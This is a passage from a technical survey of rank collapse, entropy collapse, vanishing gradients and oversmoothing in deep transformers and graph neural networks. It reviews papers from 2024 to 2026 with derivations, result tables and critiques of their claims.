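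For n Gaussian tokens with feature variance σ² and correlation ρ between every pair, they derived

values: σ² d² (1 + ρ(n − 1)),

queries: σ⁶ ((n − 1)/n) (1 − ρ)² d (n + d)

for the expected squared derivatives. With 512 tokens, 512 features and σ = 1, the query derivative is about 1.4 times as large as the value derivative when ρ = 0. When ρ = 0.5, the value derivative is about 23 times as large as the query derivative, and when ρ = 0.9, about 150 times. Token size matters too. Doubling every feature doubles the value derivative but multiplies the query derivative by eight, which gives another reason to normalise the inputs.

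To test the idea, they tried to make SGD work on a German-to-English translation task. They removed normalisation, scaled the branches by 1/√L and multiplied the attention scores by a constant, which enlarges the query and key gradients. They chose 8.5 for the constant because their formulas predicted that it would balance the gradients. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches reference translations, and higher is better. With six encoder and six decoder layers, the average scores over five runs were:

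| Method | BLEU |
| --- | --- |
| SGD, normalisation after each skip connection | 31.36 |
| SGD, scaled branches, no normalisation | 32.79 |
| SGD, scaled branches and scores, no normalisation | 35.69 |
| Adam, normalisation after each skip connection | 35.39 |
| Adam, normalisation before each branch | 35.10 |

Scaling the scores accounts for about two thirds of SGD's improvement. The result shows that a transformer can do well without Adam, but is weaker evidence about why Adam usually helps. The SGD runs had 250,000 updates and the Adam runs 100,000. Multiplying the scores by 8.5 also makes attention much less uniform, so it changes more than the gradient sizes. The authors called the evidence preliminary.

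Later work supports a broader form of the explanation. Tomihari and Sato (2025), in *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization*, studied fine-tuning and compared SGD with a method that uses only the sign of each gradient, as a stand-in for Adam. Their bound for SGD weights the curvature of the loss in each block of parameters by that block's share of the squared gradient, while their bound for the sign method weights it by the number of parameters in the block. Blocks with large gradients also tended to have high curvature, so unequal gradients make the SGD bound worse.

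*On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) puts more emphasis on curvature. In its experiments, SGD matched Adam on image networks whose blocks had similar curvature, but did worse than Adam where curvature differed between blocks, as it does in transformers. These explanations are compatible, and collapsed tokens are only one possible source of the imbalance.

### The same effect in trained networks

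The theorem does not require random weights, but it matters in practice only if trained networks reach this state. In *Force without transmission*, Hofmann and Mäder (2026) forced them into it. They trained language models with 12 or 24 layers normally for 1,500 steps, then gradually reduced the strength of the skip connections from 1 to 0.02. The tokens collapsed, and the models ended up predicting little better than a table of word frequencies.

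In 17 of the 18 collapsed networks, the gradient for the query and key weights was below 10⁻⁶ in every block, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 in healthy networks. Almost all of the remaining attention gradient was on the value weights, as the theory predicts. Collapse within a layer doesn't necessarily eliminate that layer's value gradient, but the gradient can still vanish as it is propagated back through the other layers. In the 24-layer networks, it fell from about 5 × 10⁻³ in the last block to 2 × 10⁻¹¹ in the first.

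These networks used a version of Adam, but it did not solve the problem. A possible reason is the small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that Adam adds to the divisor in its updates. A gradient of norm 10⁻⁶, spread evenly over the 32,768 query and key weights of a block, is about 5 × 10⁻⁹ per weight. The constant is then larger than the gradient, so Adam no longer fully compensates for the gradient's small size.

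Hofmann and Mäder also added loss terms that reward differences between tokens. None of these terms reversed the collapse, even though one produced a gradient about a tenth as large as the main loss did. That gradient was concentrated near the input and hardly reached the later blocks, where the collapse became complete. Restoring the skip connections to full strength multiplied the query and key gradients by about ten million or more in every block, before any weight had changed. When they restored the skip connections gradually, the tokens became diverse again in all 18 networks, although the loss stayed above that of healthy networks.

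A brief, sixteenfold increase in the learning rate pushed the stable rank of eight 24-layer networks below the collapse threshold, but their query and key gradients stayed above 10⁻⁴, and all eight recovered without intervention. This may be partly because Hofmann and Mäder computed the stable rank after subtracting the mean token. A value near 1 therefore means that the remaining differences lie along one line, but they need not be small, and the query gradient depends on their size.

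### A second failure mode

Noci and colleagues assumed uniform attention, which rules out the opposite problem, where each token attends to only a few others. Giorlandino and Goldt dropped this assumption in *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them* (2025) and found a sharp boundary between the two cases.

The boundary depends on how much the scores vary compared with the length of the text. Suppose a token's scores for T other tokens are independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation β√(log T). The largest of them is about √2 · β log T, so it contributes about T^(√2β) to the total by which the softmax divides. If no single score dominates, the total is about T^(1 + β²/2). The largest attention weight is then roughly

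T^(−(1 − β/√2)²).

When β is below √2, this goes to zero as the text gets longer. No token receives a noticeable share of the attention, and every output is close to the mean of all values. At β = √2 the exponent reaches zero, and above that point a few large scores dominate the total.

Giorlandino and Goldt derived this threshold by treating each row of attention as a random energy model, a system from statistical physics with the same mathematical form. Their version allows for correlated tokens. For normalised tokens with correlation ρ, the threshold is √(2/(1 − ρ)).

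When β is below the threshold β_c, a single attention layer without a skip connection makes all outputs nearly equal, which is called rank collapse. When β is above β_c, the sum of the squared attention weights in a row tends to 1 − β_c/β. For uncorrelated tokens and β = 1.8, this is 0.21, the same as if about five tokens shared all the attention equally, however long the text is. The random initial weights determine which tokens these are, so the pattern is unrelated to meaning. This is called entropy collapse because the entropy of the attention weights, which measures how evenly they are spread, becomes very low. The tokens stay different from each other, but training becomes unstable, and skip connections do not solve the problem.

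The authors combined these results with formulas for the other parts of a transformer and drew a diagram showing which values of β and of α, the strength of the skip connection around attention, make a 60-layer BERT trainable. Entropy collapse occurs when β is above √2, at any depth. Rank collapse occurs when β is small and the skip connections are weak. The network can train only if β is small and α is large enough, and the minimum α rises with depth.

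Their update formulas imply a simple rule for small β. Each attention layer multiplies the ratio ρ/(1 − ρ) by 1 + v/α², where v sets the scale of the value weights. With v and α both 1, the ratio doubles at every layer, which matches the powers of two in the earlier calculation. The experiments used v = 0.2. If the initial correlation is 0.05 and we ignore the feed-forward layers, which raise it further, the rule gives these correlations after 60 layers:

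| Skip strength α | Correlation after 60 layers |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9997 |
| 1.5 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.50 |

The training runs agreed with the diagram. On a dataset of short children's stories, 60-layer models with β of about 0.02 learned when α was 1.5 or 2 and failed when it was 1. Models with β = 1.8 failed at all three values of α. The main text describes all of these as 60-layer models, but according to the appendix, the models with β = 1.8 had only 12 layers, to rule out rank collapse as the cause of their failure. This is a sensible control, but it means the runs tested the entropy-collapse region at a different depth from the diagram. The boundary is also less strict in practice than in theory, because a lower learning rate partly relieved entropy collapse in a one-layer model.

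In this theory, when β is below the threshold, the query and key gradients go to zero as the text gets longer, even if the tokens are all different, because each attention weight becomes very small. When β is above the threshold, attention is stuck on arbitrary tokens. Neither setting seems to let attention learn. Giorlandino and Goldt argue that it can still learn because the token embeddings receive a gradient through the skip connections from the first step. Training changes the embeddings, which then no longer have the random geometry that the calculation assumes, so the vanishing gradient in this case is a property of the network at initialization.

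The theory also assumes that every token can attend to every other. Under a causal mask, early tokens average over too few others for the formulas to hold. In a 50-layer causal model with random weights and about 200 tokens, the formulas fitted the last 50 tokens well but not the first 50.

*Homogenized Transformers* (2026) describes a related approach of finding one phase transition in the forward pass and another in the gradients, then initialising the network where the two meet. Giorlandino and Goldt confirmed that tokens can stay distinct at unlimited depth with tanh activations. But this requires feed-forward weights so large that gradients explode.

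### Dropout and very deep transformers

Dropout, a common way to reduce overfitting, also limits how similar tokens can become during training. It sets each feature of each token to zero with probability p and divides the remaining features by 1 − p. The expected inner product between two tokens stays the same, but their expected squared lengths grow by a factor of 1/(1 − p). This multiplies their correlation by 1 − p, so with p = 0.1, even two tokens that were identical before dropout have a correlation of 0.9 after it.

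Kedia, Zaidi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Get Stable*, included this effect in formulas for the size and correlation of signals throughout a transformer, in both the forward and backward passes. They found that with dropout, the correlation between tokens levels off below 1, so tokens stop becoming more similar with depth. If each branch is as strong as its skip path and p = 0.1, the formulas give a correlation of about 0.83 after each feed-forward layer, which is still high.

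The paper credits the ReLU in the feed-forward layer as well as dropout. Its own formula does not support this. Without dropout, a feed-forward layer turns a correlation r into

1/π + r/2 + (1/2 − 1/π) r²,

which is larger than r whenever r is between 0 and 1. Dropout alone therefore keeps the tokens apart. The differences it creates are also random noise, which two copies of the same token would receive too. A correlation below 1 therefore does not show that the network has preserved information about its input, and the noise disappears when training ends and dropout stops.

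Kedia and colleagues also proposed a scaling that works without dropout. In a network of N layers, it gives each branch 2/N of the variance and the skip path the rest. At the end, the skip path still carries about e⁻², or 14 per cent, of the original variance, which keeps the correlation below about 0.86. Like the 1/√L rule, the scaling makes each branch's variance inversely proportional to depth, but it also adjusts the initial weights so that every branch starts at the right size.

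They tested it on BERT models with normalisation after each skip connection. The deeper models were narrower, to keep the number of parameters similar. The table gives the perplexity on masked words, where lower is better.

| Layers | Width | Standard | Scaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 1,024 | 14.2 | 15.5 |
| 48 | 512 | 14.8 | 13.1 |
| 192 | 256 | 17.2 | 12.9 |
| 768 | 128 | diverged | 18.4 |

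The scaling made very deep models trainable, and those with 48 and 192 layers beat the standard 12-layer model. The 768-layer model performed worst of the models that trained, possibly because it was so narrow.

In the same study, training with the recipe of Noci and colleagues diverged at both 96 and 192 layers. Kedia and colleagues attributed this to the recipe's large initial query and key weights, and reported that doubling these weights from their usual size made gradients grow 10,000-fold across 192 layers. The theory of entropy collapse may explain this. Doubling both matrices multiplies the scores by four, which for 512 normalised, uncorrelated tokens raises β from about 0.4 to 1.6, past the threshold of √2. Multiplying the scores by 8.5, as in the translation experiments, would raise β to about 3.4. Noci and colleagues had found training unstable with that factor and had to introduce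 it gradually over the first 1,000 steps.

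## Norm bounds on gradients in deep graph networks, 2024 to 2025

Through 2023, theorists of graph networks mostly studied how features change from layer to layer and paid little attention to gradients. From 2024, several groups turned to gradients, borrowing an argument from research on recurrent neural networks. These networks read a sequence one step at a time and reuse the same weights at every step. A recurrent network that reads a hundred words is in effect a hundred layers deep, so researchers had already encountered vanishing gradients in these networks in the 1990s.

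The argument uses the layer Jacobian, which is the matrix of derivatives of a layer's output with respect to its input. The backward pass multiplies the output gradient by the transposed Jacobian of every layer in turn, and the spectral norm of a product is at most the product of the norms. If every layer Jacobian has norm at most c, then after L layers

‖gradient at the first layer‖ ≤ cᴸ · ‖gradient at the output‖.

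For c = 0.9, the factor cᴸ is 0.35 after 10 layers, 0.005 after 50 and 0.00003 after 100.

The bound proves that the gradient vanishes with depth if c is below 1. If c is above 1, the gradient may still vanish, because successive layers may stretch different directions. Suppose one layer doubles the first feature and erases the second, and the next layer erases the first and doubles the second. Both layers have norm 2, but their product is zero.

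### What averaging does to the Jacobian

Arroyo, Gravina and colleagues (2025), in *On Vanishing Gradients, Over-Smoothing, and Over-Squashing in GNNs*, calculated the Jacobian of a GCN layer without an activation function. Take an input that follows an eigenvector of P across the nodes and a singular direction of W across the features. The layer multiplies its length by the absolute eigenvalue |λᵢ| and the singular value ωⱼ. The squared singular values of the Jacobian are therefore all the products

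λᵢ² ωⱼ².

For random Gaussian weights, the paper gives these products a mean of λᵢ²σ² and a variance of λᵢ⁴σ⁴ · d_out/d_in, where d_in and d_out are the numbers of input and output features. Both formulas are correct if each weight has variance σ²/d_in, but the first version of the paper sets that variance to σ², which would make the mean d_in times as large. With 64 input features and σ = 1, gradients would then explode in every direction with |λᵢ| above 1/8. The error does not affect the argument, because common initialisations scale the variance with width.

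No eigenvalue of P exceeds 1 in absolute value, so averaging can only lower the singular values. On the four-node graph from earlier sections, the squared eigenvalues of the GCN matrix are 1, about 0.32, about 0.02 and 0, which average about 0.34. If the weights preserve length, a random error signal therefore loses on average about two thirds of its squared length in one layer, whereas it would lose none without averaging. Arroyo and colleagues concluded that GCNs propagate gradients strictly worse than ordinary networks, and called the effect "extreme gradient vanishing".

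Averaging shrinks gradients in a typical direction, but the product bound depends on the largest singular value. The GCN matrix keeps one direction, e, at full strength, so its norm is 1 and the norm of the layer Jacobian equals the norm of W, just as it would without averaging. Averaging alone cannot push the bound below 1, so a proof of vanishing gradients by this route also needs weights or an activation function that contract.

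Orthogonal weights preserve the length of every vector, so they isolate the effect of averaging. After L layers the singular values are |λᵢ|ᴸ. On the four-node graph with ten layers, these are 1, about 0.003, about 5 × 10⁻⁹ and 0, so averaging has nearly erased three of the four directions and left the fourth intact. On a connected graph with n nodes, a random error signal keeps 1/n of its squared length on average, however deep the network is. With 2,708 nodes, as in Cora, its length falls about 52-fold and then stops falling. A contraction of 0.9 per layer shrinks the signal by about the same amount after 38 layers, and further layers continue to shrink it.

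The bound is also loose when the weights are random. A large square Gaussian matrix that preserves squared length on average has norm close to 2, so the bound for 100 layers is about 10³⁰, even though the expected squared length of a given signal is unchanged. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* proves that, in networks with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU, the leading singular values of the whole Jacobian at initialisation grow or shrink exponentially with depth, and it calculates the rates. Even networks that do no averaging therefore scale some directions more than others.

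Larger weights can offset the averaging to some extent. *Reducing Oversmoothing through Informed Weight Initialization in Graph Neural Networks* (2024) derives initial weights for GCNs that keep the variance of signals and gradients stable, and attributes the reduced oversmoothing to the largest singular values of those weights. *Graph Neural Networks Do Not Always Oversmooth* (2024) finds that GCNs with infinitely many features keep nodes distinct at large depth if the initial weight variance is high enough, though the variances typically used are too low.

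A single weight scale multiplies every direction by the same factor, so it cannot bring all the singular values to 1. In a linear GCN on the four-node graph, the weights must stretch signals by a factor of about 1.77 per layer to keep the slowest-decaying difference from shrinking. The component along e then grows about 300-fold in ten layers.

In some graph networks, gradients grow instead of shrinking. The graph isomorphism network (GIN) adds up the neighbours' features instead of averaging them. On the four-node graph, the matrix that adds each node's value to its neighbours' values has a largest eigenvalue of about 3.17, so with length-preserving weights a signal can grow 100,000-fold in ten layers. In their 2026 survey, Arroyo and colleagues note that GIN's gradients explode at moderate depth.

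### Contraction to zero

Arroyo and colleagues also used the layer Jacobians to explain oversmoothing. A GCN layer without a bias term maps zero features to zero if its activation function does, as ReLU and tanh do. Suppose every layer is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the distance between any two inputs by a factor of at most 1 − ε. Since zero is a fixed point, K layers then shrink the features themselves:

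‖X(K)‖ ≤ (1 − ε)ᴷ ‖X(0)‖.

The Dirichlet energy must fall too. The squared difference between two vectors is at most twice the sum of their squared lengths, and adding this up over the edges gives

energy ≤ 2 · (number of edges) · (1 − ε)²ᴷ ‖X(0)‖².

The paper presents this as a more practical explanation of oversmoothing than the usual one, in which features converge to a common pattern. The mathematics is sound, but the proof doesn't depend on averaging. Every step remains valid if P is replaced with the identity, so that nodes receive nothing from each other. The result therefore describes zero collapse, in which features become alike only because they all shrink to zero.

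Its main condition is also strong. ReLU cannot increase distances but need not shrink them, so the natural way to guarantee a contraction in a GCN is to keep s, the largest spectral norm of the weights, below 1. The argument therefore does not cover s between 1 and 1/λ, where the older theorems by Oono and Suzuki and by Cai and Wang still prove that differences between nodes disappear.

The first version of Arroyo and colleagues' abstract connected vanishing gradients to "over-smoothing". The version published at NeurIPS uses the more precise term "feature collapse".

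Adding a bias separates the size of the features from the size of the gradient. Take the two nodes from the first section, with values 1 and 0, and let each layer average them, multiply by 0.8 and add 0.1. The mean stays at 0.5 at every depth, because 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5, while the gap between the nodes shrinks to 0.4 times its size per layer. The features converge to a common non-zero value. But the bias does not enter the Jacobian, so the gradient shrinks at least as fast as 0.8ᴸ, to about 0.00001 of its original size after 50 layers. Features of ordinary size are therefore no evidence that gradients are healthy. (The reverse also happens, and gradients can keep their size while features become alike.)

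When features do collapse to zero, the weight gradients shrink by about the same factor in every layer. If each of the L layers contracts by a factor of c, the features entering layer k have shrunk by about c^(k−1) and the error signal returning to it by about c^(L−k). The weight gradient scales with the product of the two, so it shrinks by about c^(L−1) for every k. Vanishing gradients in a recurrent network follow a different pattern because new input at every step keeps the features large.

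The 2026 survey extends the contraction results to attention, where the condition is harder to meet because changing a token also changes the attention weights. In the earlier example of two tokens at δ and −δ, an attention layer turns δ into δ · tanh(δ²), which always brings the tokens closer. But the derivative of this function at δ = 1 is about 1.6, so the layer Jacobian has norm above 1 even though the tokens are getting closer.

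The survey also includes histograms of the eigenvalues of attention heads in Gemma 7B, a Google language model, and concludes that many heads are highly contractive. Eigenvalues alone do not support this conclusion. Under a causal mask, the eigenvalues are the diagonal entries of the attention matrix, which are the weights that tokens give to themselves. If every token after the first attends only to its predecessor, one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0. Yet this head copies vectors without averaging them, and its singular values are √2 once, 0 once and 1 for the rest.

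### The state-space remedy

To keep the Jacobian close to norm 1, Arroyo and colleagues rewrote a graph layer in the form of a state-space model, a type of recurrent model with a linear memory:

X(k) = Λ X(k−1) + C F(X(k−1)).

F can be any graph layer. The matrices Λ and C are the same in every layer and stay fixed during training. In the simplest case, both are multiples of the identity, and the formula describes a skip connection with fixed strengths for the copy and the branch. The paper suggests eigenvalues of about 1 for Λ and, in one illustration, 0.1 for C.

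The norm of the new Jacobian is provably at most ‖Λ‖ + ‖C‖ · ‖J_F‖, where J_F is the Jacobian of F. With the suggested values and ‖J_F‖ = 1, this bound is 1.1. It doesn't prevent vanishing gradients, but the same reasoning shows that no direction can shrink by more than 10 per cent per layer. Over 50 layers, that guarantees only that a gradient keeps at least 0.5 per cent of its original length. With random weights, gradients shrink much less than in this worst case, because the branch is as likely to add to the copy as to oppose it.

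On Cora, accuracy did not drop with depth when the eigenvalues of Λ were about 1, and the model did better than one with an ordinary skip connection. With smaller eigenvalues, the Dirichlet energy fell faster, as the bound suggests.

Cora is a poor test of whether information travels far, so Arroyo and colleagues also used tasks that depend on distant nodes. These tasks raise the problem of over-squashing, in which a node must compress information from a rapidly growing number of distant nodes into one fixed-size vector. An existing bound on how strongly one node's input can affect another node's output after k layers has two factors, one that depends on the weights and activation function and another that depends on the k-step paths through the graph. To improve both factors, they combined the state-space form with k-hop aggregation, which lets a layer collect information directly from nodes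 several edges away.

They tested the combination on two peptide datasets from the Long Range Graph Benchmark. One task is to predict a peptide's functions, scored by average precision (higher is better), and the other is to predict properties of its structure, scored by mean absolute error (lower is better). The table shows their ablation as a sequence of additions, with both scores multiplied by 100.

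| Model | Function (precision) | Structure (error) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GCN | 60.93 | 33.41 |
| with k-hop aggregation | 57.76 | 26.02 |
| and state-space form | 61.41 | 25.81 |
| and eigenvalues of Λ near 1 | 72.12 | 27.01 |

For function, where the models had forty layers, bringing the eigenvalues near 1 accounts for nearly all of the improvement. For structure, k-hop aggregation does almost all the work, and eigenvalues near 1 make the result slightly worse. The full model still beat DRew, an earlier method that combines rewiring with delayed messages, on both tasks. (DRew scored 68.05 and 27.64 at the larger feature size.)

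Results were also mixed on three synthetic tasks about distances in graphs. Changing a GCN to the state-space form cut the mean squared error about 1,500-fold for predicting a graph's diameter, 5,900-fold for the distances from one node to all others, and 1,200-fold for each node's distance to its farthest node. Moving the eigenvalues near 1 then reduced the error by only 3 per cent on the diameter and farthest-node tasks. It reduced the error about sixfold on the task of predicting distances from one node, though the runs without it varied widely. Most of the benefit here seems to come from having a direct path past each graph layer, rather than from the path's exact strength.

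### Gradient oversmoothing and gradient expansion

The contraction argument concerns the size of the gradient. Park and Kim (2024), in *Taming Gradient Oversmoothing and Expansion in Graph Neural Networks*, instead asked whether the gradients of different nodes become alike. Since the backward pass of a linear GCN has the same form as its forward pass, they carried the forward theory over. Their theorem covers connected, non-bipartite graphs. It bounds the distance between the gradient at layer k and the nearest matrix with identical rows by

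C · (q s)^(L−k), for some q below 1.

According to the theorem, all nodes receive nearly the same gradient in the first layers if qs is below 1. This is wrong for the GCN matrix on graphs with unequal degrees, because repeated multiplication by that matrix produces the degree pattern e rather than equal values.

The four-node graph is a counterexample to the theorem. If every weight is 1, then s = 1 and qs is below 1. Suppose the error starts at 1 on the hanging node and 0 elsewhere. As it passes back through many layers, it approaches the same uneven values as a feature does going forward. Its distance from the nearest constant pattern tends to about 0.049, but the theorem requires it to tend to 0.

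Measuring the distance to multiples of e instead fixes this. The eigenvalue argument from the forward pass then shows that each layer multiplies the distance by at most sλ. Gradients in a linear GCN therefore converge to a fixed pattern in which nodes of equal degree have the same gradient. This is backward oversmoothing, which can occur even if the gradient as a whole does not shrink.

Park and Kim also measured gradients in trained 128-layer GCNs and graph attention networks, using two citation networks, Cora and CiteSeer, and a network of linked web pages, Chameleon. With each of three activation functions, the differences between nodes' gradients fell exponentially towards the input. They fell fastest with GELU and slowest with a leaky ReLU that multiplies negative values by 0.8. On a graph with unequal degrees, gradients that follow the degree pattern still differ between nodes, and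 those differences fall only if the gradients shrink. The measured fall therefore probably reflects both vanishing and aligning gradients. The order of the activation functions fits this reading, since the leaky ReLU removes the least from the signal. Even so, gradient differences tracked test accuracy better than feature similarity did.

Skip connections changed the result completely. In 64-layer networks with skip connections, the differences between gradients grew towards the input in every experiment. Park and Kim call this gradient expansion. Their theorem for this case limits the growth to a multiple of

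(1 + q s)^(L−k) − 1,

which allows expansion but does not prove it. It can also be far too large. Give the two nodes from the earlier example many features each, and use random square weights that preserve squared length on average. A skip connection adds the old gradient to the new one, and the two are uncorrelated, so their squared lengths add. Differences between the nodes have eigenvalue 0.5, so their squared length grows by a factor of 1 + 0.5² = 1.25 per layer. After 64 layers, the differences are typically about 1,300 times as large. With s = 2 and q = 0.5, the theorem's bound is about 2 × 10¹⁹.

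In the same example, the part of the gradient that both nodes share has eigenvalue 1, so its squared length doubles in each layer and its length grows about four billion-fold overall. The differences between the nodes' gradients also grow, but they shrink more than three million-fold relative to the shared part, so the two gradients end up pointing in nearly the same direction. Gradient expansion and backward oversmoothing can therefore happen together, and in this example an absolute measure shows only the expansion.

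To control the growth, Park and Kim rescale every weight matrix after each training step:

W ← c W / ‖W‖_F,

where ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The spectral norm never exceeds this quantity, so s is at most c. For a typical matrix the constraint is much tighter than that. If W is a random 64-by-64 matrix and c = 1, the branch multiplies an average signal by about 1/8. That is the same as the 1/√L scaling that Noci and colleagues used in transformers, for a network of 64 layers. The shared part of the gradient then grows only about 2.2-fold over 100 layers. With this constraint, Park and Kim trained graph networks with skip connections and hundreds of layers without losing accuracy. In a network without skip connections, an eightfold reduction per layer would eliminate the gradient almost at once.

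### Propagation depth and weight depth

Adding a GCN layer adds both a round of averaging and a weight matrix. Peng, Lei and Wei (2024), in *Beyond Over-smoothing*, varied the two separately. Their model averages the features K times and then multiplies by a stack of weight matrices with no activation functions in between:

output = Pᴷ X W · W(1) W(2) ··· W(L).

On Cora, with zero or two extra weight matrices, accuracy held up until the number of averaging steps, K, exceeded about 120. Adding about eight weight matrices caused a large drop in accuracy. An ordinary GCN also gets much worse at around eight layers, so the number of weight matrices predicts the drop far better than the number of averaging steps.

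A product of matrices is a matrix, so the deep version of this model can represent the same functions as the shallow one, as long as none of its layers is narrower. The drop in accuracy must therefore come from how the model trains or how well the solution generalises.

A researcher who saw only the low Dirichlet energy might easily have blamed such a failure on averaging. With few weight matrices, the energy began to fall sharply at around K = 30, but with 16 or more it was low even when K was below 10. Multiplying by weights from the right cannot mix nodes, so the extra matrices must have shrunk the features or mapped them to directions in which the nodes hardly differed.

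Peng and colleagues also analysed the gradient, separating the effect of smoothing from the difficulty of training the weights. In a linear graph network, the separation is exact. Substituting the forward and backward formulas into the weight gradient gives, for layer k,

∂𝓛/∂W(k) = (W(1)···W(k−1))ᵀ · (Pᴸ X(0))ᵀ B(L) · (W(k+1)···W(L))ᵀ,

where B(L) is the error at the output. Its norm is therefore at most

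‖(Pᴸ X(0))ᵀ B(L)‖ · s^(L−1).

The first factor is the smoothing term. It contains all L rounds of averaging for every layer, because the rounds not applied in the forward pass up to that layer are applied in the backward pass. The second factor is the training term, which is the same in a network without averaging.

For the GCN matrix, the smoothing term approaches a fixed value as depth grows, which is zero only if the input or the error has no component along e. On the four-node graph, with one feature and both the input and the error equal to 1 on the hanging node and 0 elsewhere, the term starts at 1 and tends to 1/6, so averaging reduces it by at most a factor of about six at large depth. If each weight is 0.8, the training term is about 0.00002 at 50 layers.

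This supports Peng and colleagues' conclusion that the weights are the larger problem, at least when the error has a component along e. But their experiment on Cora can't settle the matter for all graphs, because Cora smooths unusually slowly. By Oono and Suzuki's bound, its slowest differences need about 190 steps to halve. On the dense random graphs in the same study, where λ was at most about 0.2, ten steps shrink every difference by a factor of at least ten million.

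Peng and colleagues then applied three existing remedies to the averaging steps and to the weight matrices separately. DropEdge, which removes random edges during training, slows smoothing, but deep GCNs that used it still performed poorly. GCNII did much better. It mixes some of the initial features into every layer and replaces each weight matrix W with (1 − β)I + βW, which for small β is close to the identity and hardly changes the length of a signal. Peng and colleagues attribute its success to weights that are easier to train. They also recommend keeping the upper bound on the gradient small, but add that it must be "properly constrained". This qualification matters because a vanished gradient satisfies any upper bound, so a low bound is useful only in a network that also has a path, such as GCNII's, along which the signal survives.

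## The dispute over averaging and shrinking to zero

Arroyo and colleagues proved that features can become alike just by shrinking towards zero, even without averaging. In *The Oversmoothing Fallacy*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) went further and argued that most experiments on oversmoothing had measured this shrinking. In their view, researchers had mistaken an old problem of deep networks for one specific to graphs, and had spent years designing remedies for the wrong cause.

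### Switching the averaging off

Park and colleagues compared four versions of 128-layer GCNs and graph attention networks: the full network, one without averaging, one without the activation function, and one with averaging only. The version without averaging is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each node separately. They left all weights at their random initial values because networks this deep would not train.

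With ReLU, three standard similarity measures fell exponentially, at about the same rate with or without averaging. They fell much more slowly without ReLU. Histograms showed that the features in the full networks collapsed to zero within the first few layers.

The initial weights explain much of this. Glorot initialisation, the default in the graph library PyTorch Geometric, gives the weights of a square layer a variance of 1/d, where d is the number of features. Multiplying by such a matrix preserves a vector's squared length on average by itself, but ReLU then removes half of it, because it sets negative outputs to zero and the outputs are as likely to be negative as positive. Over 128 layers, this halving alone shrinks the typical length by a factor of 2⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁹.

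He initialisation doubles the weight variance to 2/d to compensate for ReLU. When Park and colleagues used it, the measures fell much more slowly and the features kept more of their size. Nodes still become more alike, even in an MLP. By a standard calculation for a very wide ReLU network with He initialisation, two inputs that start at right angles have a cosine of about 0.87 after 10 layers and 0.998 after 128. One minus the cosine falls roughly as the inverse square of depth, far slower than exponential decay.

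Park and colleagues list nine earlier studies whose code uses Glorot initialisation, including one of their own and the papers by Oono and Suzuki and by Rusch and colleagues. In *Rethinking Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Deidda and colleagues (2025) defend the idea of oversmoothing but agree on this point, noting that most studies reporting a falling energy used untrained or barely trained networks, in which small initial weights probably reduced all features to zero.

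So these measures can fall without averaging. Park and colleagues also concluded that the influence of averaging is "marginal", but this is harder to support because a loss of half the squared length per layer would hide a good deal of averaging, and the measures in this experiment do not separate shrinking from averaging.

### Two processes with the same energy

Take two connected nodes with values 1 and 0. One network halves both values in every layer and does no averaging. The other replaces each value with three quarters of itself plus one quarter of the other. The energy, which is the squared difference between the nodes, is the same for both networks at every depth:

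| Layers | Values, halving | Values, averaging | Energy of either | Energy ÷ squared length, halving | Energy ÷ squared length, averaging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5, 0 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.25, 0 | 0.625, 0.375 | 0.0625 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.001, 0 | 0.5005, 0.4995 | 0.000001 | 1 | 0.000002 |

Only the last two columns, which divide the energy by the squared length of the features, distinguish the networks.

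Roth (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs*, used this ambiguity to resolve a contradiction in the literature. In theory, GCN features approach a pattern that depends on node degree, but Rusch and colleagues had measured convergence to equal values at all nodes. On a connected graph with unequal degrees, only all-zero features fit both descriptions. Features must shrink to zero if the largest spectral norm of the weights is below 1. In Roth's 128-layer networks with random weights on Cora, the energy and the squared length of the features fell together. When Roth doubled all the weights, neither went to zero.

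Roth therefore proposes distinguishing oversmoothing from a norm that shrinks to zero. If falling energy were enough to define oversmoothing, a network that only multiplies every feature by 0.9 would oversmooth, even though its nodes exchange no information.

### Starting with identical features

Park and colleagues also tested whether a network can learn when its nodes start out identical. They gave every node the features of the first node in the dataset and left the labels unchanged. On all five datasets, GCNs reached at least 91.3 per cent of their accuracy with the real features, and on Chameleon they exceeded it. Attention networks and MLPs failed to learn from the identical features.

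The rows of the GCN matrix do not sum to 1, so averaging identical values gives unequal results. On the four-node graph from earlier sections, a feature that is 1 everywhere becomes about 1.18 on the node of degree 3, 0.96 on the two nodes of degree 2 and 0.85 on the hanging node. Later layers add information about the degrees of neighbours, then of their neighbours, and so on. Nodes that are close together in a citation network have similar surroundings and often the same topic, which probably explains why this degree information is enough to classify papers. Accuracy with identical features also rose with depth on Cora and PubMed.

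An MLP has no access to the graph, and attention leaves identical vectors identical, so both kinds of network must make the same prediction for every node.

Park and colleagues concluded that GCNs can escape from oversmoothing, but averaging drives a GCN towards the degree pattern e, not towards identical features. A GCN without biases or normalisation can never leave this pattern, because averaging, weights and ReLU only turn multiples of e into other multiples of e. A bias adds the same constant to every node, which breaks the pattern and lets the next layer pick up information about neighbours. For attention networks, identical features are the true limit, and those networks did not recover, which supports part of the theory that the test was meant to challenge.

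### A thousand layers

In a more practical test, Park and colleagues trained GCNs on eight datasets with depths from 1 to 1,024 layers, stopping at 64 or 512 on the two datasets that needed too much memory or computation. They compared plain networks with ones that had skip connections, batch normalisation or both. Each remedy alone reduced the loss of accuracy at large depth, and accuracy stayed stable with both. The combination was also more consistent across depths than DropEdge, PairNorm and SkipNode, three methods designed to counter oversmoothing.

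This is good evidence that deep GCNs can train, but it does not show what had stopped them. Batch normalisation subtracts each feature's mean over the nodes and divides the result by its standard deviation. The subtraction removes a value that all nodes share, leaving their differences, and the division prevents collapse to zero. Batch normalisation would therefore help whether the cause was averaging or shrinking to zero. Skip connections also counteract both problems.

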